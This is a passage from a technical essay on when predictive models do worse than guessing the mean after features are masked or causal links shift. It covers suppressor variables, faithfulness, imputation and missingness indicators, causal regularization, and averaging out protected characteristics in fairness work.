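A variable that strengthens another variable's weight in this way is a suppressor. Paul Horst coined the term in 1941 for variables that improve prediction despite having no correlation with the outcome (Tzelgov and Henik, *Suppression situations in psychological research*, 1991). In an example Horst gave later, pilots' verbal ability had almost no correlation with their skill at navigation, but adding it to a regression that already contained technical ability made the predictions considerably better. Verbal ability received a negative weight, which removed variation in the technical scores that was unrelated to navigation.

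At $a=-b/c$, $X_1$ is a suppressor of this classical kind, and the ratio $s$ equals one minus its squared correlation with the proxy. The source predictor therefore does worse than the mean when the suppressor accounts for more than half of the proxy's variance, which requires a correlation above about 0.71 in absolute value. In the numerical case, $X_1$ accounts for 90% of it. In Horst's pilot example, losing the verbal scores would have done as much damage only if two different abilities were very closely related. Since $s$ cannot be negative here, a classical suppressor can cause overshoot but not reversal.

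Most suppressors therefore do not make the predictor worse than guessing the mean when they disappear. At $a=-0.1$, for example, including $X_1$ raises the proxy's weight from 0.70 to 1, which is suppression, but the source predictor still narrowly beats the mean in the target.

### Is the cancellation a coincidence?

Zhou and colleagues' choice of $a$ makes two causal effects cancel exactly, which violates faithfulness. One could object that a failure depending on such a coincidence is a mathematical curiosity.

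Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, study the same three equations and make the objection precise. They treat the three coefficients as a point in a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. The points where some correlation vanishes despite a causal connection form a handful of surfaces inside the cube, one of which is $b+ac=0$. A surface has no volume, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it.

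The harmful region does have volume, because the condition is an inequality. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the link can miss the point of exact cancellation by 1.7 in either direction, and the risk will still be at least twice the outcome variance. The volume is also easy to work out for Uhler and colleagues' cube. The product $abc$ is negative half of the time. When it is, the source predictor loses to the mean if $|c|<2|ab|/(1+a^2)$, which for uniformly distributed coefficients has a probability of $\tfrac12\ln 2$. The harmful share of the cube is therefore

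$$\tfrac14\ln 2\approx 17\%,$$

and half of that share consists of reversals. Extending the cube to coefficients between −3 and 3 gives 19%.

Random coefficients thus fairly often make the predictor worse than guessing the mean, but seldom much worse. When no coefficient exceeds 1, the target risk is at most a third larger than the outcome variance. With coefficients of up to 3, it can reach 5.3 times the variance. The unlimited losses in Zhou and colleagues' proof require effects that are very large relative to the noise and nearly cancel.

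Uhler and colleagues found that near-cancellation is much more common than the zero-volume argument suggests. They generated 10,000 random causal networks for each setting and counted those in which at least one correlation that should have been visible fell below a threshold. In networks of ten variables with an average of two neighbours, about 90% had such a correlation below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001. Keeping the individual coefficients away from zero helped in sparse networks but made little difference in dense ones, where several strong effects can offset each other. These shares don't measure how often masking is harmful, because they count any weak correlation in the network, including those that are weak because a single coefficient is small, and a predictor loses little when such a feature disappears.

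Near-cancellation also occurs in non-linear relationships, as Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found with a similar test in *Since Faithfulness Fails*. Even in networks of six variables with an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the simulated distributions had every expected correlation above 0.03, and only 20% had them all above 0.1.

A different reply is that the same data can arise with no cancellation at all. Kim (2019) applied causal discovery algorithms to Horst's pattern of correlations and found that classical suppressors have the same causal structure as instrumental variables. An instrumental variable is one that is related to the outcome only through the feature it influences, and economists use such variables to estimate causal effects. In the simplest structure of this kind, the suppressor affects the proxy, a hidden factor affects both the proxy and the outcome,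 and the suppressor has no effect on the outcome. The numerical case can be rewritten in exactly this form:

$$X_2=-3X_1+H,\qquad Y=H+\nu_Y,$$

with the hidden factor $H$ in the place of $\nu_2$. Every variance and correlation is the same as before, so the source weights are still 3 and 1 and the target risk is still 10 against a variance of 2. But $X_1$ is now mere interference in the measurement of $H$, and no coefficient has to take a special value. The algorithms settle on this kind of structure because they assume faithfulness and take the absence of a correlation as evidence against a causal effect. If $X_1$ does affect the outcome by two offsetting routes, they will get the causes wrong, but the prediction error after masking is the same under either account.

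A mechanism can also produce cancellation, as in Kennaway's control systems. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) concede that cancellation may be unlikely in a randomly chosen model, but argue that it is very likely in engineered and evolved systems. In their example, gene A affects gene C directly and also affects gene B, which compensates and holds C steady. Suppressing A then leaves C unchanged, so A would appear irrelevant to C even in an experiment. The direct effect appears only if the experimenter also holds B fixed. They infer the frequency of such cases from how these systems work, and their own tests use synthetic data, so they do not count how often cancellation happens.

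A model that predicted C from A and B, and then lost access to A, would be in the same position as Zhou and colleagues' source predictor. It could do worse than guessing the mean even if the compensation were poor. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, this happens whenever the route through the proxy offsets between 6% and 194% of the direct effect. If it offsets half, which would be poor regulation for a cell or a thermostat, the model's squared error is 2.4 times that of guessing the mean.

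## Partial masking and the value that fills the gap

So far every record in the target has lacked the causal feature. More often, only some do. Suppose that a random fraction $m$ of target records show a zero in place of $X_1$, while the source records are still complete. The source predictor's risk is still 1 for people whose $X_1$ is visible and $1+b^2$ for the rest, so its average risk is

$$r^t(\beta^s)=(1-m)\cdot 1+m\,(1+b^2)=1+mb^2.$$

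When $b=3$, $c=1$ and $a=-3$, the outcome variance is 2, and the risk reaches that level at $m=1/9$. Losing one value in nine therefore removes the whole benefit of having the two features. The threshold depends on the link $a$. At $a=-1$ the variance is 6, and more than five values in nine must be missing for the predictor to do worse than the mean. At $a=3$ the variance is 38, and the predictor does better than the mean however many values are masked.

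### Three predictors at half masking

With half the values masked, the source predictor's risk is 5.5. To find the best linear predictor for such data, we can use the least-squares formula again. Zeros in half of the records halve both the mean square of the recorded $X_1$ and its average product with $X_2$:

$$E[\tilde X\tilde X^\top]=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&-1.5\\-1.5&10\end{bmatrix},\qquad E[\tilde XY]=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

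The resulting weights are 0.545 and 0.182, which are the source weights of 3 and 1 divided by 5.5. For other values of $m$, the divisor is $1+9m$. A predictor that also receives a missingness indicator can do better, because it can use $3X_1+X_2$ when $X_1$ is visible and $0.1X_2$ when $X_1$ is masked.

| Predictor | Risk when $X_1$ is visible | Risk when $X_1$ is masked | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
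| Source predictor | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Best linear predictor without indicators | 1.67 | 1.97 | 1.82 |
| Best predictor with indicators | 1 | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| Mean outcome | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without indicators, the model must use the same weights for two groups of people who need different ones. The compromise loses most of the accuracy available for the first group to avoid large errors in the second.

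A linear model needs both the indicator and its product with the proxy $X_2$, so that the weight on $X_2$ can change when $X_1$ is masked. Adding only the indicator as a third feature would not help, because masking is random and the indicator alone is therefore unrelated to the outcome and gets a weight of zero. Zhou and colleagues note that data with indicators may require more complex models than the complete data would.

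In this example, a flexible enough model could detect masking without the indicator. A normally distributed $X_1$ is practically never exactly zero, so an exact zero almost certainly means the value was masked. This does not work for yes/no fields, where zero is a common true value.

### When zero is not the mean

Zero has been a fairly mild choice of fill-in value up to now because it is the mean of $X_1$. Suppose instead that $X_1$ has mean $\mu$, with the variance still 1, and that masked records show a constant $k$. The source predictor's risk becomes

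$$r^t(\beta^s)=1+mb^2\big(1+(\mu-k)^2\big).$$

Filling with the mean gives the earlier result. Filling with zero adds $mb^2\mu^2$, while the outcome variance does not depend on $\mu$ at all. If every record lacks $X_1$, the source predictor now does worse than the mean when

$$b^2\mu^2>c^2(1+a^2)+2abc.$$

This can happen without any confounding. With no link ($a=0$), the condition is $|b\mu|>|c|$. If $b=3$ and $c=1$, the mean of $X_1$ only has to be more than a third of a standard deviation from zero.

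Many real features are much further from zero than that. Systolic blood pressure might average 120 with a standard deviation of 15, which puts zero eight standard deviations below the mean. With the same weights and no link, the risk is $1+585m$ and the outcome variance is 11, so the predictor does worse than the mean once 1.7% of the readings become zeros.

Unlike the error from confounding, this error shifts the average prediction, by $mb\mu$. Filling the gaps with the feature's mean removes this extra error but leaves the original $mb^2$ error.

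### Filling with the expected value

A better fill-in value uses the proxy. In the source, the average $X_1$ among people with a given $X_2$ is

$$E[X_1\mid X_2]=\frac{a}{1+a^2}X_2=-0.3X_2.$$

Putting this into the source predictor wherever $X_1$ is masked gives

$$3\times(-0.3X_2)+X_2=0.1X_2,$$

which is the target-optimal prediction. The same holds for any coefficients, since $b\cdot aX_2/(1+a^2)$ is $dX_2$, exactly the correction that the proxy's weight needs. The source weights were never wrong for a person whose $X_1$ is known or well estimated. With this filling, the risk at half masking falls from 5.5 to 1.45 without any change to the weights and without any outcome data from the target. The analyst does need to know which values are masked, and the link has to be the same in both places.

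Multiple imputation, a standard method for handling missing values in medical research, fills each gap several times with random draws from the plausible values instead of once with their average. The randomness helps researchers estimate coefficients and their uncertainty, but it adds error to a prediction. In the example, averaging predictions over $M$ draws has a risk of $1.9+0.9/M$ for people whose $X_1$ is masked. This is 2.8 with one draw and 2.08 with five, which is still slightly worse than guessing the mean.

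The weights also have to suit the filling method. The linear predictor in the table has weights of 0.545 and 0.182, which are optimal when gaps are filled with zero. If the gaps are filled with $-0.3X_2$ instead, the filled values are much more accurate, but the risk stays at 1.82. For people with a masked $X_1$, the total weight on the proxy falls from 0.182 to 0.018. The best weight is 0.1, so the total goes from too high to too low by the same amount. Lowering the risk to 1.45 requires refitting the weights to the newly filled data.

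Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, tested such mismatches in 600 simulated scenarios, each with a yes/no outcome and two predictors, one of which had missing values. Whatever the reason values were missing, when gaps were filled with the mean in deployment, models were poorly calibrated (their predicted risks did not match actual risks well) unless the developers had also filled gaps with the mean. The researchers recommend choosing the method for deployment first, then using the same one to develop and test the model. They recommend multiple imputation that includes the outcome if users must always enter every value.

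Tsvetanova and colleagues give QRISK, a widely used score for cardiovascular risk, as an example of a mismatch in practice. Its developers used multiple imputation, which suits use on patients with complete data, but in practice the score fills gaps with typical values. They say that this situation would ideally require two separate models, but they did not measure how much accuracy QRISK loses.

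### Two copies of one feature

Zhou and colleagues' Redundant Features example involves no cancellation. Both features equal a hidden variable $Z$ with mean zero, and the outcome is $Y=Z+u_Y$. The first copy has a missingness rate of $1-\epsilon$ in the source and $\epsilon$ in the target, and the second copy has the reverse. With $D=1-\epsilon+\epsilon^2$, the best linear weights in the source are

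$$\beta^s_1=\frac{\epsilon}{D},\qquad \beta^s_2=\frac{1-\epsilon}{D}.$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the weights are 0.11 and 0.99, so the predictor relies almost entirely on the copy that will mostly disappear. Zhou and colleagues derive the excess risk of this predictor and of a constant guess. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$r^t(\beta^s)=\operatorname{Var}(Y)-\sigma_Z^2\,\frac{3\epsilon(1-\epsilon)(1-2\epsilon+2\epsilon^2)}{(1-\epsilon+\epsilon^2)^2},$$

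where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance of $Z$. The term after the minus sign is positive for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, so the risk approaches the outcome variance as $\epsilon$ shrinks but never passes it. If $Z$ and $u_Y$ both have variance 1, the source predictor's risk at $\epsilon=0.1$ is 1.73, against an outcome variance of 2 and a lowest linear risk of 1.10. Both copies push the prediction in the same direction, so masking one of them moves the prediction towards zero, which is the mean outcome.

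The guarantee disappears when the features are not centred. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues let $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the source predictor's risk at $\epsilon=0.1$ was 1.26 times the outcome variance. We can trace this excess to the mean. A regression with a constant, fitted on the source, is

$$0.09+0.1\tilde X_1+0.9\tilde X_2.$$

In the target its average prediction is 0.18, while the average outcome is 0.5. Without outcome noise, its risk is 1.23 times the variance, close to the simulated figure. Adding 0.32 to every prediction would lower the ratio to 0.82. (Zhou and colleagues describe noise with a variance of 1, but no predictor could then get below 0.8 times the outcome variance. Their best ones reached 0.17, so the simulated noise must have been much smaller.)

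In the same simulation, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had a ratio of 0.17 when fitted on the source, as good as when fitted on the target. If either copy is 1, $Z$ must be 1, and the chance that both copies are masked is 9% before and after the swap. The best non-linear rule is therefore the same in source and target, although the best linear weights are reversed.

Using a more flexible model helped less in a 0/1 version of Confounded Features with the same swapped rates. When fitted on the source, the linear model had a ratio of 1.10, XGBoost 0.48 and a small neural network 0.32, while models fitted on the target reached about 0.20.

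### What an indicator changes

With indicators, a predictor can treat each pattern of visible features as a separate case, which is why flagging the gaps turns a missingness shift into a covariate shift. For random masking, Zhou and colleagues' proof is short. Let $x_{\text{vis}}$ be the visible values and $\xi$ the pattern of masks. By Bayes' rule,

$$P^s(Y\mid x_{\text{vis}},\xi)=\frac{P^s(\xi)\,P(Y,x_{\text{vis}})}{P^s(\xi)\,P(x_{\text{vis}})}=P(Y\mid x_{\text{vis}}).$$

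Only the probability of the pattern differs between source and target, and it cancels. A shift therefore changes how many people have each pattern but not what the visible values imply about their outcome. The proof also works if the masking depends on other features, as long as those are always recorded. For example, a clinic could order a test only for patients over 60 and record everyone's age.

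Cancelling $P^s(\xi)$ requires that it be nonzero. In the original Confounded Features example it is zero, because every target record lacks $X_1$ and no source record does. The optimal rule for masked records has not changed, but least squares can't learn it because the indicator is constant in the source. Reweighting can't help either, because there are no source records like the target's to give more weight.

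An analyst who knows the masking is random can still work out the rule from complete source data by regressing the outcome on $X_2$ alone or by filling in $-0.3X_2$. That knowledge comes from an assumption about why values go missing, not from the indicator.

In the two-feature example, a few masked source records would be enough to fit a separate regression on $X_2$. With 100 of them, its expected excess risk would be roughly 0.02. This gets harder as the number of features grows, because $d$ features have $2^d$ possible masking patterns.

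### Masking during training as a penalty

If the source itself has randomly masked values, the fitted weights are smaller and the predictor depends less on any one feature. Zhou and colleagues show why, with a proof adapted from work on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. First divide the visible values of each feature by $1-m_j$, where $m_j$ is its missingness rate, so that the masks do not change the average prediction. Then average the squared error over all possible masks:

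$$E_\xi\Big[\Big(Y-\sum_j\beta_j\frac{\xi_jX_j}{1-m_j}\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(Y-\sum_j\beta_jX_j\Big)^2+\sum_j\frac{m_j}{1-m_j}\,\beta_j^2X_j^2.$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary squared error on complete data. The second is the variance that masking adds to the prediction. It grows with the square of each weight, which makes it an L2 penalty. *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models* (2023) similarly shows that, with equal missingness rates, regression on zero-filled data amounts to ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty) on complete data. The penalty's strength depends on the share of missing values. More data does not weaken it, because each additional record adds to both terms.

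In the numerical case, suppose that an analyst deliberately masks $X_1$ in a random share of the training records. The penalty applies only to the weight on $X_1$, but the weight on the proxy falls too, because $X_2$ is useful only as long as $X_1$ cancels most of it. Both weights shrink by the same factor:

| Share of training records without $X_1$ | Weight on the proxy | Risk if $X_1$ is always visible | Risk if $X_1$ is always masked |
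|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.22 | 3.72 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 1.48 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 1.67 | 1.97 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 1.76 | 1.91 |

Masking a tenth of the records removes more than two thirds of the damage from losing $X_1$ entirely, but raises the error by 0.22 when $X_1$ is available. To be sure of doing better than guessing the mean, the analyst would have to mask more than four ninths of the records, which gives up most of the benefit of having $X_1$. An analyst who knows that $X_1$ will be unavailable should leave it out. If indicators will show whether $X_1$ is available, the analyst can avoid the trade-off by fitting a separate rule for each case.

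### Ignorable shifts

Rockenschaub and colleagues study the case with indicators. They call missingness ignorable if the probability of a gap depends only on visible values, and a shift ignorable if this is true in both source and target. They prove that an ignorable shift doesn't change the best possible predictor for each pattern of gaps, though other shifts generally do. If doctors skip a blood test for patients who look healthy, and the record doesn't show how patients looked, a missing test is a sign of health. Once the test becomes routine, a missing test no longer suggests that the patient is healthy.

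Any method that finds the best source predictor will therefore also do well after an ignorable shift, even if it gives biased estimates of the complete-data relationship. Many statisticians had considered such methods unsafe. But the theorem applies to unlimited data, so the researchers also ran simulations. They generated 100,000 training samples with 50 correlated features and a non-linear outcome, masked half of the values, and tested the fitted models on data with either 25% or none of the values missing. For comparison, they trained the same methods on data like the test data.

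The theoretically best predictor was stable under ignorable shifts, as the theorem requires, and lost only a little accuracy when the probability of a gap depended on the hidden value itself. The fitted models were less stable. NeuMiss, a neural network that takes incomplete records directly, was among the most accurate methods when half of the values were missing in both training and testing. But it repeatedly did worse than predicting the mean on complete records, even though they contained more information.

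Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that NeuMiss extrapolates badly to records with few gaps because the computation it applies to complete records is hardly trained. The pattern frequencies support this explanation. When each of 50 features is missing half of the time at random, only about one record in 2,000 has 37 or more visible features, but more than half do when the missingness rate falls to 25%. A training set of 100,000 will almost certainly contain no complete records. Every pattern has a positive probability in the source, so the theorem applies, but the model has to extrapolate to nearly all the patterns in the target data. When the researchers changed the network to pass complete records through unaltered, this version stayed closest to the best predictor as the missingness rate fell, but it was less robust when the rate rose.

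A rise in missingness between training and testing was not always harmful. Some imputation methods did better on data with 50% of values missing when trained with 25% missing than when trained with 50%, possibly because the more complete training data gave them more information about how the features are related.

The largest failures came when the gaps depended on the outcome. NeuMiss and an imputation method with missingness indicators then used the pattern of gaps to predict the outcome, and on the source data they did even better than the true complete-data rule. After the shift, they often did worse than predicting the mean. Two methods that fill gaps with random draws and ignore the pattern had the highest source error but kept their accuracy after the shift, so a team choosing by source performance would have picked the models that failed.

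These results come from a single outcome function. The researchers repeated the tests with real features from US birth records, but the outcome and the gaps were still artificial. In those tests, the ranking of the methods changed somewhat, and the imputation method with indicators was the least robust to shifts.

### Whether to use the pattern at all

If gaps can be informative in the source and meaningless or misleading in the target, it may be safer to ignore them. Catoire and colleagues describe this as a choice between two quantities. A missingness-conditional prediction uses the visible values and treats the absence of the others as evidence about the patient, while a missingness-unconditional prediction uses only the visible values. Both need a different rule for each set of visible features, such as $3X_1+X_2$ or $0.1X_2$ in the numerical case. The two predictions are identical under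 random masking.

The conditional prediction has the lower risk as long as the reasons for gaps stay the same. It is also easier to learn, because an analyst can fit a separate model to each pattern of gaps, whatever their cause. The unconditional prediction is unaffected by a missingness shift, but estimating it usually requires assumptions about why values are missing that cannot be confirmed from the data. Catoire and colleagues recommend deciding between the two before designing the model, by weighing the extra information against the risk of a shift. They did not test the effect of a shift.

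In their data from a trauma centre in Bordeaux, 147 of 678 patients had severe injuries. Staff had not recorded whether a patient's blood oxygen was low for 33% of the severely injured, against 14% of the others. The rate of severe injury was therefore about 40% among patients without this entry and about 18% among those with it.

A predictor that used only this gap would lower the mean squared error from 0.170, the variance of the outcome, to 0.163. If a new policy left the same share of entries blank, but at random, the same predictor's error would rise to 0.177. This loss relative to guessing the mean equals the earlier gain, because both equal the variance of the predictions. If staff instead recorded blood oxygen for everyone, the predictor would give every patient a risk of 18%, and its error would be only about 0.0015 above the outcome's variance. The harm therefore depends on both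 how informative the old pattern was and what replaces it.

Catoire and colleagues also compared full models on these patients, with no shift. Fitting a separate model for each pattern gave a mean squared error of 0.165, slightly better than guessing the mean. Multiple imputation gave 0.228 without indicators and 0.299 with them, both clearly worse than guessing the mean. The researchers attribute the 0.299 mainly to the lack of interaction terms, which also makes an indicator useless in the two-feature example. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a regression with a constant should not normally do worse than the mean on patients like those it was fitted on, and both versions also did badly for the 424 patients with complete records.

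Other hospital data favour the conditional approach more clearly. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) predicts bloodstream infections caused by central lines, which are catheters placed in a large vein. Models with indicators generally did better than models that handled gaps in other ways, and they took the least time to prepare. But the researchers advise caution, because changes in clinical practice can alter the relationship between a gap and the outcome, especially in records covering many years.

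## Which causal arrangements make a shift harmful

Masking alters the records but leaves patients and doctors as they were. Other shifts alter how the features arise, as when clinics prescribe donepezil at different stages of dementia. In the two-feature example, the link changes from $a$ in the source to $a'$ in the target, while the direct weights $b$ and $c$ and the noise terms stay the same.

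Changing the link also changes the error of guessing the mean, because the outcome variance becomes $(b+a'c)^2+c^2+1$. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, changing the link from 3 to −3 lowers this variance from 38 to 2. After such a change, a predictor can do worse than guessing the mean because its error has grown, or because the mean has become a much better guess.

### Three predictors, two shifts

An analyst with complete source data could deploy any of three predictors. The full predictor, $bX_1+cX_2$, has the lowest source risk. The proxy-only predictor, $(c+d)X_2$, is the best fit without $X_1$. The direct-weight predictor, $cX_2$, weights the proxy only by its own effect. Few analysts would choose the direct-weight predictor for its source performance, but the full predictor reduces to it when $X_1$ is recorded as zero.

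After a link change, their errors are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{full:}\quad &\nu_Y\\
\text{proxy-only:}\quad &(b-da')X_1-d\,\nu_2+\nu_Y\\
\text{direct-weight:}\quad &bX_1+\nu_Y
\end{aligned}$$

and their risks are $1$, $(b-da')^2+d^2+1$ and $b^2+1$. Only the proxy-only predictor's risk depends on the new link. Let the source link be 3, so that $d=0.9$ and the proxy-only weight is 1.9:

| Predictor | Source risk | $X_1$ masked | Link changes to −3 | Both |
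|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (3 and 1) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Proxy-only (1.9) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Direct-weight (1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean outcome | 38 | 38 | 2 | 2 |

Leaving $X_1$ out raises the error only slightly in the source, and masking $X_1$ then has no effect on the predictions. But if the link reverses, the proxy-only predictor's squared error is 17 times that of guessing the mean. For people with a proxy value of 3, it still predicts an outcome of 5.7, although their average outcome is now 0.3. Dropping a feature that will be unavailable after deployment is therefore good advice only if the link holds.

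The full predictor is unharmed because the new link changes only how often each pair of feature values occurs. The average outcome for each pair stays the same, so the change is a covariate shift for this predictor. For a predictor that receives only the proxy, the same change is a concept shift, because a given proxy value now goes with a different value of $X_1$.

Even a weak reversal of the link can cause harm. The proxy-only predictor does worse than guessing the mean at any link between about −60 and −0.017. If the link disappears, the predictor still does slightly better than the mean, with a risk of 10.81 against a variance of 11. A shift to a link of 3.33 helps, because the $X_1$ terms in the predictor's error cancel and its risk falls to 1.81, below its source risk.

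### The weight with the best worst case

Suppose that $X_1$ will be unavailable and the analyst has no idea what the new link will be. A predictor with weight $w$ on the proxy has a target risk of

$$\big(b+(c-w)a'\big)^2+(c-w)^2+1.$$

If $w$ differs from $c$, the risk grows without limit as the link gets stronger in either direction. If $w=c$, the risk is $b^2+1$ whatever the link. The direct weight is therefore the only one whose risk is bounded over all possible links. Zhou and colleagues showed that this same weight can do worse than guessing the mean by an arbitrarily large factor.

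This result holds whenever the link might be zero, even if extreme links are ruled out. At $a'=0$ the risk is $b^2+(c-w)^2+1$, so no weight can guarantee a risk below $b^2+1$, and the weight $c$ guarantees exactly $b^2+1$. An analyst who knows that the link lies between 1 and 3 can do better. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, a weight of 2.5 guarantees a risk of at most 5.5, compared with 10 for the direct weight.

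The answer also depends on the measure of the worst case. With these coefficients, guessing the mean is the only choice whose $R^2$ never falls below zero. Any positive weight does worse than the mean at a link of −1, where the best weight is −0.5, and any negative weight does worse at a link of 3, where the best weight is 1.9. But guessing the mean can lead to a much larger squared error than using the direct weight. At a link of 10, the mean's risk is 171, while the direct-weight predictor's is still 10. The direct weight limits the error when the outcome varies widely, but it performs worst relative to the mean when the outcome hardly varies.

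### When the cause varies more or less

The link can also stay fixed while the distribution of the causal feature changes. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) consider a cause, such as smoking or socioeconomic status, that affects both people's current health and their health years later. The cause may be missing from the data, and its distribution can differ between places and periods.

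If the causal feature has variance $\sigma^2$ in the target, the best weight on the proxy is

$$c+\frac{ab\,\sigma^2}{1+a^2\sigma^2}.$$

This weight equals $c$ when the cause does not vary and approaches $c+b/a$ as the cause's variance grows without limit. At the limiting weight, the error is $\nu_Y-(b/a)\nu_2$, which does not contain $X_1$, so the risk is the same however the cause is distributed. Oberst and colleagues point out that this invariant weight is the best choice only if the cause can vary without limit, so they look for a compromise.

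Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary squared error. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the part of the squared error that one could predict from the cause. In the two-feature example, the resulting weight is

$$c+\frac{ab(1+\lambda)}{1+a^2(1+\lambda)}.$$

This weight minimizes the worst possible risk when the mean square of the cause can be up to $1+\lambda$ times its source value. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 gives the direct weight, zero gives ordinary least squares, and very large values approach the invariant weight. These are the risks with $b=3$, $c=1$ and $a=1$:

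| Weight on the proxy | Cause constant | Variance 1 (source) | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 1 | 10 | 37 |
| 2.5 (least squares) | 3.25 | 5.5 | 12.25 |
| 3.4 (compromise, $\lambda=3$) | 6.76 | 7.12 | 8.2 |
| 4 (invariant) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 (mean outcome) | 2 | 18 | 66 |

The compromise raises the source risk from 5.5 to 7.12 and lowers the risk at a variance of 4 from 12.25 to 8.2. If the cause becomes constant, every weight in the table except the direct one does worse than the mean, even though all three coefficients are positive. The sign condition for masking does not apply here because a constant cause, unlike a masked one, no longer produces differences in the outcome between people. A predictor that uses the proxy to infer the cause is then responding to noise.

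Protecting a predictor against a more variable cause also makes it more sensitive to changes in the link. If the link changes from 1 to −1, the risk is 10 with the direct weight, 23.5 with the least-squares weight and 46 with the invariant weight, compared with an outcome variance of 6.

The penalty requires some information about the cause during training. Oberst and colleagues assume that the analyst has noisy measurements of it, which the deployed predictor never receives. (They call these measurements proxies, but the measurements play a different role from $X_2$.) A single measurement makes the penalty too weak, because noise hides part of the relationship between the cause and the error. If only half of the measurement's variance comes from the cause, a penalty with $\lambda=3$ protects up to a variance of 2.5 instead of 4. The analyst generally cannot tell from one measurement how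 noisy it is, and so cannot correct for this. Two measurements with independent noises solve the problem, because the covariance between the measurements then comes entirely from the cause.

One test of the method used hourly air pollution data from five Chinese cities. Each model was fitted to weather data from three seasons and tested on the fourth, which gave 20 combinations of city and season. Temperature served as the measurement of seasonal change, available in training but not in the test. In 11 combinations, the procedure for choosing $\lambda$ selected zero, which is ordinary least squares. In the other nine, the penalty lowered the average squared error from 0.537 to 0.531. A version that also used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season reached 0.525.

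One comparison closely resembles masking. A model fitted with temperature was given the test season's average temperature in place of the actual temperatures when making predictions. Its average error was 0.569, higher than the 0.537 of a model that had never used temperature. It did better than that model in four of the nine combinations, but its error was 0.150 higher in the worst one. The fill-in value was correct, so the higher average error more likely came from the weights on the other weather measurements, which were suited to a known temperature.

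### Averaging out a feature on purpose

Some analysts choose the direct weight for reasons unrelated to shifts. Laws often forbid lenders and public agencies to base decisions on characteristics such as race. If an analyst leaves such a characteristic out, least squares adds the omitted-variable term $d$ to the weight on any correlated feature, such as a credit score or a postcode, so the model still uses the characteristic indirectly.

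Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method to prevent this, which they illustrate with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. The analyst first fits the model with the protected characteristic included, so that the other features get weights free of its influence. To make a prediction, the analyst then averages over the characteristic's distribution in the whole population, and two people who differ only in that characteristic receive the same prediction. In the two-feature example this gives

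$$b\,E[X_1]+cX_2=cX_2,$$

which is exactly what the full predictor computes after masking.

With $a=b=c=1$, a model that uses the characteristic has a risk of 1. The risk rises to 1.5 if the characteristic is dropped and the model refitted, and to 2 if the characteristic is averaged out. If the correlated feature is dropped as well, the model can only predict the mean outcome, and its risk is 6. In general, the risk from averaging is $a^2b^2/(1+a^2)$ higher than the risk from dropping the characteristic and refitting. This difference equals the excess risk from masking.

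Pope and Sydnor conclude that their method removes proxy effects while preserving accuracy that would be lost by banning the contentious correlated features. In the two-feature example, this is true unless the direct effect and the effect through the proxy oppose each other strongly enough to push the model's mean squared error above the outcome variance. For example, older loan applicants might tend to have higher credit scores, which help them, while loan officers discriminate against them directly. If the two effects nearly cancel, age has almost no overall relationship with approval. A model that averages out age would then overestimate the approvals of older applicants and could predict the officers' decisions less accurately than the mean does.

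But those decisions may be the wrong standard. If the direct effect $b$ consists entirely of discrimination, a fair outcome would be $cX_2+\nu_Y$. When $a=b=c=1$, averaging has a risk of 1 against fair outcomes, the lowest possible, and dropping the characteristic has a risk of 1.5. The ranking reverses because the omitted-variable term reproduces part of the discrimination.

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, made both comparisons with about two million US mortgage applications from 2018. Tenev randomly changed approvals of Hispanic and Latino applicants to denials until their denial rate had doubled from 9.5% to about 19%. XGBoost models then learned from the altered decisions, and Tenev tested them against both the altered and the original ones:

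| | Ethnicity left out | Ethnicity averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| AUC against the altered decisions | 0.776 | 0.770 |
| AUC against the original decisions | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Predicted denial rate, Hispanic and Latino applicants | 17.3% | 13.5% |

Averaging lowered AUC by 0.006 when measured against the biased decisions. Against the original decisions, it raised AUC by 0.001, which is too small to mean much, especially as Tenev gives no confidence intervals. The predicted denial rate fell much more, but only about half of the way back to 9.5%.

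Unlike the linear example, machine-learning models also let features interact. In the original data, Hispanic and Latino applicants had higher denial rates overall, but among applicants whose debt payments exceeded 80% of their income, they had a lower rate than others (75% against 80%). A single direct effect of ethnicity cannot describe both differences. When the minority is small, averaging also produces predictions close to those for the majority, so it can lose patterns specific to the minority. With interactions, the averaged predictions may be too high or too low overall, though rescaling can correct this.

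The method also depends on where the discrimination enters. In a second test, Tenev changed approvals to denials in the neighbourhoods with the highest shares of Hispanic and Latino residents. The bias then operated through location, so averaging out ethnicity alone would have left it in the location weights. Averaging out county as well removed much of the bias, but also any legitimate information that location provided.

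### Without a link, or without an effect

If the causal feature has no effect on the proxy in the source ($a=0$), masking $X_1$ removes information but leaves the weight on $X_2$ correct, so the source predictor cannot do worse than guessing the mean.

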